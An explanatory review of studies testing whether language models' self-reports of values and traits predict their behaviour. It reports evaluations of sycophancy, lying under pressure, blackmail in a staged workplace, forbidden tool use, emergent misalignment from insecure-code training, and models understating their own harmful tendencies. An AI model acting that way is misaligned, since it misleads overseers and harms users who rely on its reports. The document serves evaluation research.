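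Moral values are hard to compare partly because the dilemmas and the MFQ define the foundations differently. In one loyalty dilemma, someone must decide whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager. Reporting the colleague counts as loyal, presumably to the team, and advice to protect the colleague counts against loyalty. The MFQ, however, has an item about standing by family members who have done something wrong. One of the purity dilemmas is about telling a friend that she smells, whereas the MFQ has items about chastity and God. The scoring also treats advice that takes no clear side as supporting no foundation, so a model that hedges will score low on all five.

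The models also gave similar advice. The most deferential one supported authority in 34% of the dilemmas about it and the least deferential in 23%, a difference of about seven dilemmas out of 60. Jung and colleagues had to drop one model that didn't follow the task instructions, which left 16. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The MFQ scores were also unstable. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, between 28% and 60% of a model's answers changed. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

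observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of task)

If the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.38.

Averaged over the 16 models, the advice looks more like the questionnaire profile. It supported fairness in 65% of the relevant dilemmas, care in 56%, purity in 51%, loyalty in 37% and authority in 28%. The dilemmas differ between foundations, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable, but most recent models also put fairness and care first on the MFQ. A questionnaire might therefore describe what assistants have in common without showing which of two assistants will defer more to a boss.

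### How much of the gap comes from the method

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue that forced choices create much of the mismatch. A model with no preference between creativity and adaptability still has to pick one, and that near-random pick counts as much as a firm one. They repeated Chiu and colleagues' experiment with 24 models, but in some conditions they let the models reply that the two values were equal or that it depends. They left those neutral replies out of the rankings.

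| Neutral replies allowed | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely between models |
| When stating values | Markedly higher for most models |
| When stating values and in dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

The match between Llama 3.1 405B's stated values and its choices, for instance, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could be neutral about values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. In that condition, more capable models also tended to have a closer match (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). So a model's stated values can be fairly informative about its choices if it only has to rank the values it distinguishes between. The wording may also have helped, because the new questions ask which value should take priority when two conflict, which is closer to a dilemma than asking which value is more important.

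In the last row, many models answered "it depends" or "equal" to most of the dilemmas. This left too few choices for a meaningful ranking, so the low correlations don't mean that the models became less consistent. Neutral replies also made up 48% to 100% of answers about stated values, depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on about 84% of Gu and colleagues' general questions, even though they had asked it to choose. They understandably left it out of the comparison, but an assistant that declines to state a principle and then acts on one is an important case for anyone who relies on self-reports.

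Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of values in the system prompt, with instructions to follow it strictly. This should have helped if the models were simply failing to apply their stated values. A few models did improve, but many got worse, including the Claude models, which got worse consistently.

How well a model's statements match its behaviour can also depend on whether both come from the same conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that, with a detailed questionnaire and a single session, models' self-reports predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. In separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but was almost unchanged for two other tasks. Within a conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and stay consistent with them, so only separate sessions test whether a questionnaire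 predicts how the model will later behave with another user.

### Whether choices measure values better

Models' choices are more stable than their stated values. In Huang and colleagues' study, rewording the prompt changed questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average and dilemma results by 2.5%. Chiu and colleagues also found that the rankings revealed by models' choices agreed better across five subject areas than stated rankings did across five wordings. But this stability can come from the options offered rather than from the model. In Huang and colleagues' dilemmas, the choices of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or above, and the models' average correlated with the human average at 0.99. The results may mostly reflect which kinds of action tend to be sensible, in which case they contain little information about any particular model.

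Models' choices in the dilemmas of Chiu and colleagues do reveal different values. Care was a top-three value for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but came 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The values revealed by these choices also predicted results on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests. This is the best evidence that dilemma choices measure something beyond the dilemmas. Stated values might have predicted HarmBench results equally well, but Chiu and colleagues collected stated rankings for only two models, too few to test this.

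Calling these choices "revealed preferences" is also a loose use of the term. Economists infer revealed preferences from actual choices, such as which coffee a shopper buys. A model that picks option A in a story about a hospital is only stating what it would do, and its answer has no consequences for it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which 20 models must carry out the tasks they choose. The models preferred similar tasks, such as explaining concepts and troubleshooting. These preferences are about work, and the method would be harder to apply to values such as loyalty or authority.

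A dilemma choice is therefore a different measure of values, and whether it is a better one depends on the behaviour a researcher wants to predict. An AI agent that has found falsified data must either report it or not, so a forced choice imitates its situation reasonably well. An assistant giving advice can set out both sides and leave the decision to the user, so a test that forbids this leaves out part of the behaviour it is meant to predict. The subject of the dilemmas matters too. If a model ranks privacy highly in dilemmas about rogue AI systems, that is weak evidence that it will leave a patient's diagnosis out of an email to their employer.

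## Checking self-described persona traits against behaviour

Researchers have tested models' descriptions of their character, such as how agreeable, cautious or wordy they are, more thoroughly than their descriptions of their values. In these studies, a model describes itself on a questionnaire, and the researchers then observe its behaviour. None of the researchers asked models for a political label, but "moderate" is at least as broad a self-description as "agreeable", so the same difficulties probably apply to it.

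### Personality scores and laboratory tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 assistants a Big Five personality questionnaire and another on self-regulation (controlling impulses and sticking to goals). The assistants ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The assistants then did text versions of tasks that psychologists use with people.

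| Behaviour | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them |
| Stereotyping | Pairs names typical of Black and white people with words such as "good" and "bad" |
| Honesty about knowledge | States its confidence in factual answers, which the researchers compare with its accuracy |
| Consistency of confidence | Reviews each answer and states its confidence again |
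| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user gives the opposite opinion |

Research on people suggested which traits should go with which behaviours. For example, self-regulated people tend to take fewer risks, and agreeable people tend to conform more. About 24% of the associations between traits and behaviours in the models were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant associations ran in the direction expected from research on people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Among all associations, the share in the expected direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, and only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

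The results for individual models compare 27 runs of one model (three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats) rather than different models, a weakness they share with Nunes and colleagues' test of moral hypocrisy. The Big Five also predict single behaviours only weakly in people, with correlations that seldom exceed 0.20, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*.

Han and colleagues' second experiment avoids the first problem by creating large differences on purpose. They gave the models an agreeable persona, then tested how well questionnaire answers and behaviour predicted whether the persona was present. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it was present by about 50 (a logistic regression coefficient of 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03). Across three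 ways of writing the persona, the largest coefficient for sycophancy was 0.32, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. A self-regulated persona also changed the questionnaire answers but had no clear effect on risk-taking.

An agreeable character doesn't have to change its mind about a moral dilemma, so sycophancy may be a poor test of an agreeable persona. To address this, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) first tested the scenarios for *ActTraitBench* on people and kept 11 in which people's decisions correlated with the matching trait (correlations of 0.21 to 0.54). In most of the 14 models they tested, assigned personas still showed more consistently in questionnaire answers than in decisions. Badly chosen tasks are therefore unlikely to fully explain the gap that Han and colleagues found.

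### Scenarios built from the questionnaire

Researchers can also match a questionnaire to a task statement by statement. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) started with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded 155 of them as statements about giving advice. For example, a statement about trying to see the other person's side when upset became a recommendation that people do so.

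A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 passed. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%.

Each of the 25 models gave 20 short replies to every scenario, with instructions to recommend exactly one action. Ten people also chose their preferred action. When Taubenfeld and colleagues compared self-reports with advice, they used only the scenarios on which fewer than 70% of these people agreed. A model that generally recommends considering the other side may sensibly advise against it when the other side's view is harmful, without contradicting its self-report. Where people disagree, a model's advice is more likely to reflect its own tendency.

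All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the contested scenarios. Their self-reports also often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait than others. The relation between self-reports and behaviour was even weaker without the filter for consensus.

The result for impulsiveness is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because the midpoint of an agreement scale doesn't correspond to choosing the impulsive option in half of the scenarios. The researchers had selected scenarios that divided people, and someone who generally opposes acting on impulse might still choose the impulsive option in many of them. The failure to predict the order of the models doesn't depend on a midpoint, but the models gave such similar advice that there was little difference to predict. Even when people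 were evenly split, on average at least 83% of the replies from ten models favoured the same action.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also compared the statements within each model, which avoids both problems. If self-reports are informative, a model should follow statements it strongly agrees with more often than those it weakly agrees with. The relation was inconsistent, and negative for several traits.

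### A questionnaire written for assistants

All these questionnaires were written for people. Psychologists developed the Big Five largely from the words people use to describe one another, but assistants may differ from one another in other ways, such as how often they refuse harmless requests or add disclaimers. If so, the failures above might show only that the questionnaires use the wrong traits, and a model might describe itself accurately if asked about things assistants do.

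Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 new items about assistant behaviour. Of these, 240 are statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". For the other 60, the model reads a description of a situation and picks which of four replies it would be most likely to give. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. A factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, sorted 100 of the statements into five traits.

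Contreras tested behaviour with 20 everyday user messages, four for each trait, and collected five replies per model to each message, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on all five traits. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated every reply except those from their own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models, and the last column gives the reliability of the people's ratings.

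| Trait, and what a high score means | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness: adapts to the user, engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference: stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness: cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness: original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
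| Verbosity: adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

The questionnaire itself looked very reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was at least 0.93 for every trait, and Contreras found the same five traits when analysing the two halves of the runs separately. A habit of agreeing with items is unlikely to explain these results for responsiveness, deference and guardedness, because those scales contain enough items worded in each direction. It is harder to rule out for boldness and verbosity, which kept few reversed items.

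Yet the self-reports correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09 on average (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost two standard deviations below average on self-reported guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report was close to average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. The correlation of 0.51 between people's and AI judges' ratings shows that the models did behave in recognisably different ways, which their self-reports mostly did not reflect.

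Human trait words are therefore not the main cause of the gap, though Contreras's test has limits too. The main analysis used replies to all 20 messages for every trait, and some messages, such as a request for restaurant tips, give a model little opportunity to be guarded. On the four messages written for guardedness, the correlation between self-report and people's ratings rose from −0.14 to 0.35. That is weak evidence at most, because it rests on six to nine ratings per model and isn't statistically significant.

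The item format may matter as well. The items where models picked a likely reply ranked them in an order almost unrelated to the one from the statements on the same subjects (average correlation −0.07). Both formats are self-reports, so a model's description of its typical behaviour doesn't predict even the reply it picks as likely in a particular case. Contreras compared only the statements with observed behaviour, so the other format might have matched it better.

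### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Random error weakens correlations, so noisy ratings could make an accurate self-report look inaccurate. Dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings) corrects for this.

To estimate the reliability of the ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into two random halves and checked how well the halves agreed. For verbosity, the reliability was 0.31. The self-reports were much more repeatable, at 0.994. Given these two values, the highest correlation to expect from an accurate self-report is 0.56, the square root of 0.994 × 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that, so the corrected correlation is 0.71.

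For guardedness, the same correction only moves the value from −0.14 to −0.18. People's ratings were most reliable for this trait, so noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The corrected values for the other three traits are also small, between −0.18 and 0.26.

The correction makes the estimate for verbosity larger but no more certain, so verbosity may not be the exception it appears to be. Its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70 before correction. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, which extends past the maximum possible correlation of 1. The data are therefore compatible with both no correlation and a perfect one. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

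Some other results suggest a real link. When Contreras analysed each message separately, the correlation for verbosity was positive for 13 of the 20 messages and averaged 0.22. Models with higher self-reported verbosity also made more unrequested offers of further help (correlation 0.35), but wrote only slightly more words (0.12). Many of the verbosity items are about extras such as disclaimers and offers, which helps explain the difference. Contreras suggests that post-training may put less moral weight on elaboration than on caution, so models' answers about elaboration would be less biased towards what is socially desirable.

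### Why AI judges can make a self-report look valid

The responsiveness scale had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. If Contreras had used only AI judges, the scale would have seemed fairly accurate. One possible reason for the gap is that post-training teaches models similar ideas of how a good assistant sounds. Those ideas could shape both a model's description of itself and another model's judgement of its replies, so the two would agree even if users judged the replies differently.

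Agreement among several judges wouldn't reveal this. When Contreras controlled for the replies' length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation with the judges' ratings rose to 0.67.

However, part of the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 may be noise. The judges rated all 2,500 replies and people rated only 300, so the people's averages are less precise. If the judges' averages contained no random error and people were measuring exactly the same thing, a correlation of 0.53 with the judges would appear as 0.53 × √0.47 = 0.36 with people. The observed 0.18 is lower than that, but with only 25 models the remaining difference could easily be chance. Contreras describes the pattern as suggestive, which seems right.

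AI judges do much better when the task is narrow. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 detailed scoring rules for each scenario, and on 200 responses it agreed closely with the median of four human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.905). Taubenfeld and colleagues' judge only had to decide which of two actions a reply recommended, and it was right in all 100 cases they checked. "Adapts to the user" is much less specific, so ratings of it can depend far more on a shared idea of what good replies look like. Even for a concrete trait, a judge may rely on the wrong cue. In Contreras's data, the judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, while people's ratings had a correlation of 0.44.

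### When self-reports did predict behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by the team behind *The Personality Illusion* and one new co-author, provides the strongest evidence in favour of self-reports. It replaces broad traits with questions about a specific action in a specific situation, based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions predict their actions. For example, a model rates how far it intends to turn over cards carefully in a given card game, rather than how cautious it is in general.

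Eleven models answered such questions and then did the task in the same conversation, with no instruction to be consistent. Each questionnaire asked about one of two policies, such as sticking to one's own judgement or deferring when uncertain. The researchers scored how well the model's behaviour fitted the policy it had just been asked about, and correlated the scores with its answers across 54 runs per model. They repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour in one setting matched its behaviour in the other.

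| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

On the three tasks other than implicit bias, the correlation within one conversation averaged 0.40. In people, intentions typically correlate with behaviour at between 0.25 and 0.50. A Big Five questionnaire given under the same conditions predicted almost nothing on these tasks, with correlations of 0.07 or less. Broad trait questions therefore partly explain the earlier failures.

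For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when they were measured in separate conversations, because the behaviour changed. The self-reports stayed fairly similar (a correlation of 0.59 between settings). Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave way to the user after questions about independent judgement, but did so most of the time when those questions were not in the conversation. The questionnaire had worked like an instruction, so a safety test run in the same conversation would have found little sycophancy in models that show plenty of it with ordinary users.

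On implicit bias, by contrast, the models' behaviour hardly depended on the conversation. The link between stated intentions and behaviour remained, but it was negative. The researchers compare this to people who try hard to suppress their prejudices and end up showing more of them. There may be a simpler explanation. If a model always endorses fairness and rejects snap judgements, but always makes the same stereotyped pairings, its behaviour will always match the policy it rejects, and that alone produces a strong negative correlation. When the researchers tested whether changes in a model's stated intention went with changes in its behaviour, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.16.

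Self-reports of honesty held up best in a new conversation, probably because a model's handling of confidence depends more on its training than on what the questionnaire has just mentioned. But the average of 0.53 comes mostly from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which scored between 0.86 and 0.97. Seven of the other eight models scored 0.15 or less. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations.

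Assigning personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but it didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

### Choosing items, sessions and raters

The items should name the behaviour that matters. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant will give in to a user who disagrees should ask about that situation, not about agreeableness. For politics, asking what the assistant would recommend to a user who asks about rent control is a better starting point than asking "Are you a moderate?" Specific wording isn't enough by itself. Contreras's items were also specific, but they described typical behaviour, while the planned-behaviour questions referred to the exact task that followed.

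A second questionnaire can't replace a behavioural test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* found that two questionnaires on the same values or traits ranked them similarly within a model, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. But questionnaire scores had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.31 with the probabilities that models assigned to different replies to real users' questions. Rewording the items to make their purpose less obvious also made the models' answers less consistent. The replies were a fair test, because people's questionnaire scores did predict which of them they identified with.

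A small gap between self-report and behaviour doesn't prove that the self-report is accurate. In Yang and colleagues' study, the smallest Qwen3 model had a smaller gap than people did (0.189 against 0.445), but only because its self-reported and behavioural scores both stayed near the middle of the scale. Any comparison should therefore also report how much the scores vary.

Developers should measure behaviour in a new conversation, with the same system prompt that users will get. Running the task again after the questionnaire is also useful, because a large change in behaviour shows that the questions themselves affect the model. Developers may be able to use this effect. An agreeable persona barely changed sycophancy, but questions about independent judgement nearly eliminated it in some models. An instruction about the specific behaviour may therefore work better than a description of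 character.

People should rate at least a sample of the replies, and it has to be large enough. Contreras had a median of 37 ratings per model, which gave a reliability of only 0.31 for verbosity. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability from k times as many ratings:

new reliability = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

With R = 0.31, reaching 0.80 takes about nine times as many ratings, or roughly 330 per model. More distinctive behaviour or clearer scoring rules would reduce that number. AI judges can rate the remaining replies if their ratings match people's on the shared sample. Researchers should check this match separately for each trait.

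All this takes far more work than the questionnaire, and for a single assistant the rated replies already measure its traits. Validating a questionnaire is worth the effort mainly when the questionnaire will later replace behavioural tests, for example on each new version of a model. Even then, each new version needs at least a small behavioural check of its own, because the honesty questionnaire worked well for three models but failed for most of the others.

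## Testing whether a self-report is about the model that gives it

A model can predict its own behaviour without any information specific to itself. Assistants behave alike in many ways, and their training text contains many descriptions of assistants, so a prediction of what a typical assistant would do will often be right for the model that makes it. Such a prediction doesn't show how the model differs from other assistants or from its own previous version.

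The invented figures below show how a generic prediction can be mistaken for self-knowledge. Model A predicts how often, in each of five subjects, it will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The other columns show how often each of three models does.

| Subject | A's forecast for itself | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Law | 20% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
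| History | 30% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Chemistry | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Philosophy | 50% | 40% | 70% | 40% |

A's forecast correlates at 0.80 with A's behaviour, but it also correlates at 0.80 with B's and with C's, so the match doesn't show self-knowledge. The forecast captures a pattern common to assistants, which tend to hold firm on geography and give way on philosophy. It doesn't capture how A differs from the other two, giving way unusually often on law and unusually rarely on history. When the average of B's and C's behaviour is subtracted from A's, the difference has a correlation of exactly zero with the forecast.

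A description that fits every model equally can't explain how models differ, so it can't produce correlations across models, such as Contreras's. It can produce correlations within one model, including those between a model's ranking of values and its choices in dilemmas. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that earlier studies of stated and revealed behaviour had no baseline for how well one could predict a model without querying it.

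### Nine behaviours, twelve model entries

Blandfort and Pawar supplied that baseline. Their 12 entries cover nine models from six developers. Six small and mid-sized models have one entry each, while Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each have two, one with reasoning and one without.

Each of the nine evaluations measures how often a model behaves in a particular way across a range of situations. Two use exam questions to measure how often the model answers correctly and how often it gives up a correct answer under pushback. A third offers extra points for an answer the model believes is wrong. Four others measure demographic bias in decisions such as loans, use of a forbidden tool under pressure, lying under pressure, and blackmail and similar acts in a staged workplace. In the remaining two evaluations, the model plays an airline's customer-service agent, and the measures are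 how often it breaks the airline's rules and how often it hands the customer to a human. None of the evaluations measures political positions or labels.

The researchers compared 15 ways of predicting these rates and scored each by how well its predictions correlated with the measured rates across situations. A method that gave the same number for every situation scored zero. The main results are averages over models and evaluations.

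| What the predictor is given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about capable AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Showing a model the items it was tested on helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked just as well as asking about "you". The difference between the two was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.03. A third approach, giving each model its own measured rates in other situations, produced a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. The best predictor was the average of the other models' measured behaviour, which correlated at 0.53 with the target model's, but it is available only to someone who has already run the evaluation on other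 models.

The 0.35 in the table overstates how well other models' self-reports predict a model's behaviour, because averaging several forecasts reduces random error. For a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of the others. On the data used to choose their settings, the advantage of a model's own answers had seemed larger for the forbidden-tool test (0.21) and exam accuracy (0.17), but on the held-out test data it was −0.11 and 0.03.

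Overall, models' answers fitted their own behaviour only 0.02 better than other models' behaviour, which suggests that they weren't using much knowledge of themselves. The generic question might still draw on some self-knowledge, because a model asked what AI agents usually do could work out what it would do and report that. An early analysis of exam accuracy showed some sign of this, as models' predictions about another named model fitted their own accuracy (0.28) slightly better than the named model's (0.21).

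Item-informed self-predictions may still contain a small signal. After removing what the other models' behaviour could predict, they had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), mostly from predictions about demographic bias and giving way under pushback. This could be self-knowledge, or the items could reveal something about AI behaviour that this group of models doesn't reflect.

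Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the frontier models' self-reports correlated with behaviour 0.02 more strongly than the small models' did. The interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

### Noise ceilings

Random error in the measured rates also lowers these correlations, as it did with people's ratings in Contreras's study. If a model gives way on half of 20 questions, the standard error of that rate is about 11 percentage points. Suppose the model's true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then

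reliability = 20² / (20² + 11.2²) = 0.76

noise ceiling = √reliability = 0.87

Even a perfect forecast of the true rates would correlate at only 0.87 with the measured ones. If the true rates varied by only 10 points, that correlation would fall to 0.67.

Blandfort and Pawar used simulation to estimate the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow for each model on each evaluation, and dropped model-evaluation pairs with a reliability below 0.5. For self-predictions based on the exact items, the median ratio of the observed correlation to this ceiling was 0.27, so noise is not the main reason for the poor results.

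The ceiling also helps to show how much there was for a model to know about itself. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the ceiling, the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is roughly

self-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the self-specific share is 56%. For exam accuracy it was about 4%, because models find the same subjects hard, so a failure to show self-knowledge there means little. For breaking the airline's rules it was about 97%, but that test had only seven situations per model, and the model saw only how each conversation began. Demographic bias is a better test, because the share was 76%, there were 33 comparisons per model, and the items contained everything the model needed. Only seven of the 12 entries had reliable enough data, but on those seven the self question and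 the generic question both reached 0.26.

### A flattering shift

The word "you" did consistently make the models' answers more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate below their answer for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when given only a description and by 9 points when given the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher than agents in general, by 7 points with the description and 2 with the exact items. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, but all six harmful behaviours shifted in the same direction.

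Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question as a substitute because it is less biased on average, but its individual predictions are no closer to the truth. With only a description, the mean absolute error was 27 points for the generic question and 25 for the self-report. But on the test with extra points for wrong answers, the generic question was more biased. Its answers were 31 points too high on average, while the self-reports were 2 points too low.

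The two questions also seem to get different kinds of answers. A model asked about itself often states a policy ("I would not") instead of estimating a frequency, as it does when asked about assistants in general. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of individual answers to "would you" were exactly zero, against 49% when the same question was about assistants in general. A denial of having political views may also be a policy statement.

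### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know their own tendencies, developers might be able to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions about behaviour. They then tested whether each model could predict its own acquiescence, or tendency to answer yes, on 40 kinds of question left out of the training.

All four models improved, but the training also changed the behaviour they were describing. Gemma 4 31B's behaviour changed little, and its correlation rose from 0.76 to about 0.95 whether the researchers used its behaviour from before or after the training. Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour changed the most, and its correlation rose from 0.46 to either 0.74 or 0.93, depending on which they used. A developer therefore has to measure the behaviour again after training before judging whether the new self-description is accurate.

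Even then, part of an improvement may have nothing to do with self-knowledge. Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41 after training, but the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves a gain of 0.29 specific to Gemma. The same calculation gives gains of between 0.07 and 0.14 for the other three models. These gains did not carry over consistently to self-reports about giving way under pushback or about exam accuracy.

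Training Llama to predict its next reply didn't help it describe how it usually behaves either. Its accuracy at predicting features of that reply, such as the second word, rose from 46% to 74% on new prompts, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour only rose from 0.18 to 0.19.

### Planting a trait and asking about it

Other researchers train a model to have a trait and then check whether its description of itself changes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices, without describing the behaviour, and found that the models described themselves as risk-seeking. They found the same with other undescribed behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

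*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, published in February 2026, tracked models' self-descriptions across two stages of training. The researchers first trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. This kind of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

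To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts, collected ten replies to each prompt and scored the worst reply. For the self-ratings, they used four question formats to ask each model which of two opposite traits, such as harmless or harmful, applied to it. In one format, the model indicated its choice by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages. The table shows averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

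| Stage | Trivia: measured harm | Trivia: self-rating | Code: measured harm | Code: self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.07 | Near 0 | 0.07 | Near 0 |
| After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After corrective training | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between measured harm and self-rating was 0.79. Self-ratings clearly moved with behaviour as harm increased. During the reversal, the trivia models' self-ratings recovered much further than their behaviour, mainly because of the two smaller models. Anyone relying on the self-ratings at that point would have thought these models were nearly harmless.

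The trivia result may also have a simpler explanation. These models had learned to answer questions wrongly, and for an assistant, "harmful" is the wrong answer to "Are you harmless or harmful?" On separate questions about what they would prefer to do, they chose the harmful option 92% of the time, compared with 19% for the code models. The two groups differed much less in measured harm. The code models are better evidence of self-knowledge, because their self-ratings rose even though their training didn't teach them to give false answers. But the researchers didn't ask either group about AI systems in general, and a model that had come to describe all AI as harmful would have given the same self-ratings.

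In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) calls a model's self-description grounded if it would change accordingly when the model's state was different. Researchers can test this by changing a trait and checking whether the description changes to match. A true description can fail this test. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because its developer trained it to say so. Similarly, "I'm politically neutral" could be accurate without being grounded.

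Lindsey altered models' internal activity directly instead of retraining them. While a model worked, Lindsey added the pattern for a concept such as "bread", then asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, reported correctly about 20% of the time. Being able to report a momentary internal state may have little to do with knowing one's politics.

Training a model to deny things about itself can suppress such reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B noticed 10.8% of planted concepts. When the researchers disabled the internal direction associated with refusals, the figure rose to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model that denies having political views might likewise be able to report more than it does. However, Blandfort and Pawar let models admit to a behaviour indirectly, by reporting only how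 many items on a list applied to them. The models' answers did not correlate with their behaviour, so this method revealed no hidden self-knowledge.

### How both sets of results can hold

Blandfort and Pawar's correlations test whether a model can report in which situations it is more likely to misbehave. The planted-trait studies test whether a model's self-description changes when its overall level of a trait does. A model might correctly report that it has become reckless but not whether it is more reckless with money or with medicine. It would then pass the planted-trait test and fail the correlation test.

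Blandfort and Pawar argue that models' statements about their overall level are also generic, because other models' self-reports understate a model's behaviour by almost exactly as much as its own do. But that match is nearly guaranteed when the figures are averaged over all the models, since both averages contain the same reports. The size of the errors is more informative. When models were given only a description, a model's own reports missed its measured rates by 25 points on average, and the mean of the other models' reports missed by 23. If models knew their own level well, their own reports should have been closer.

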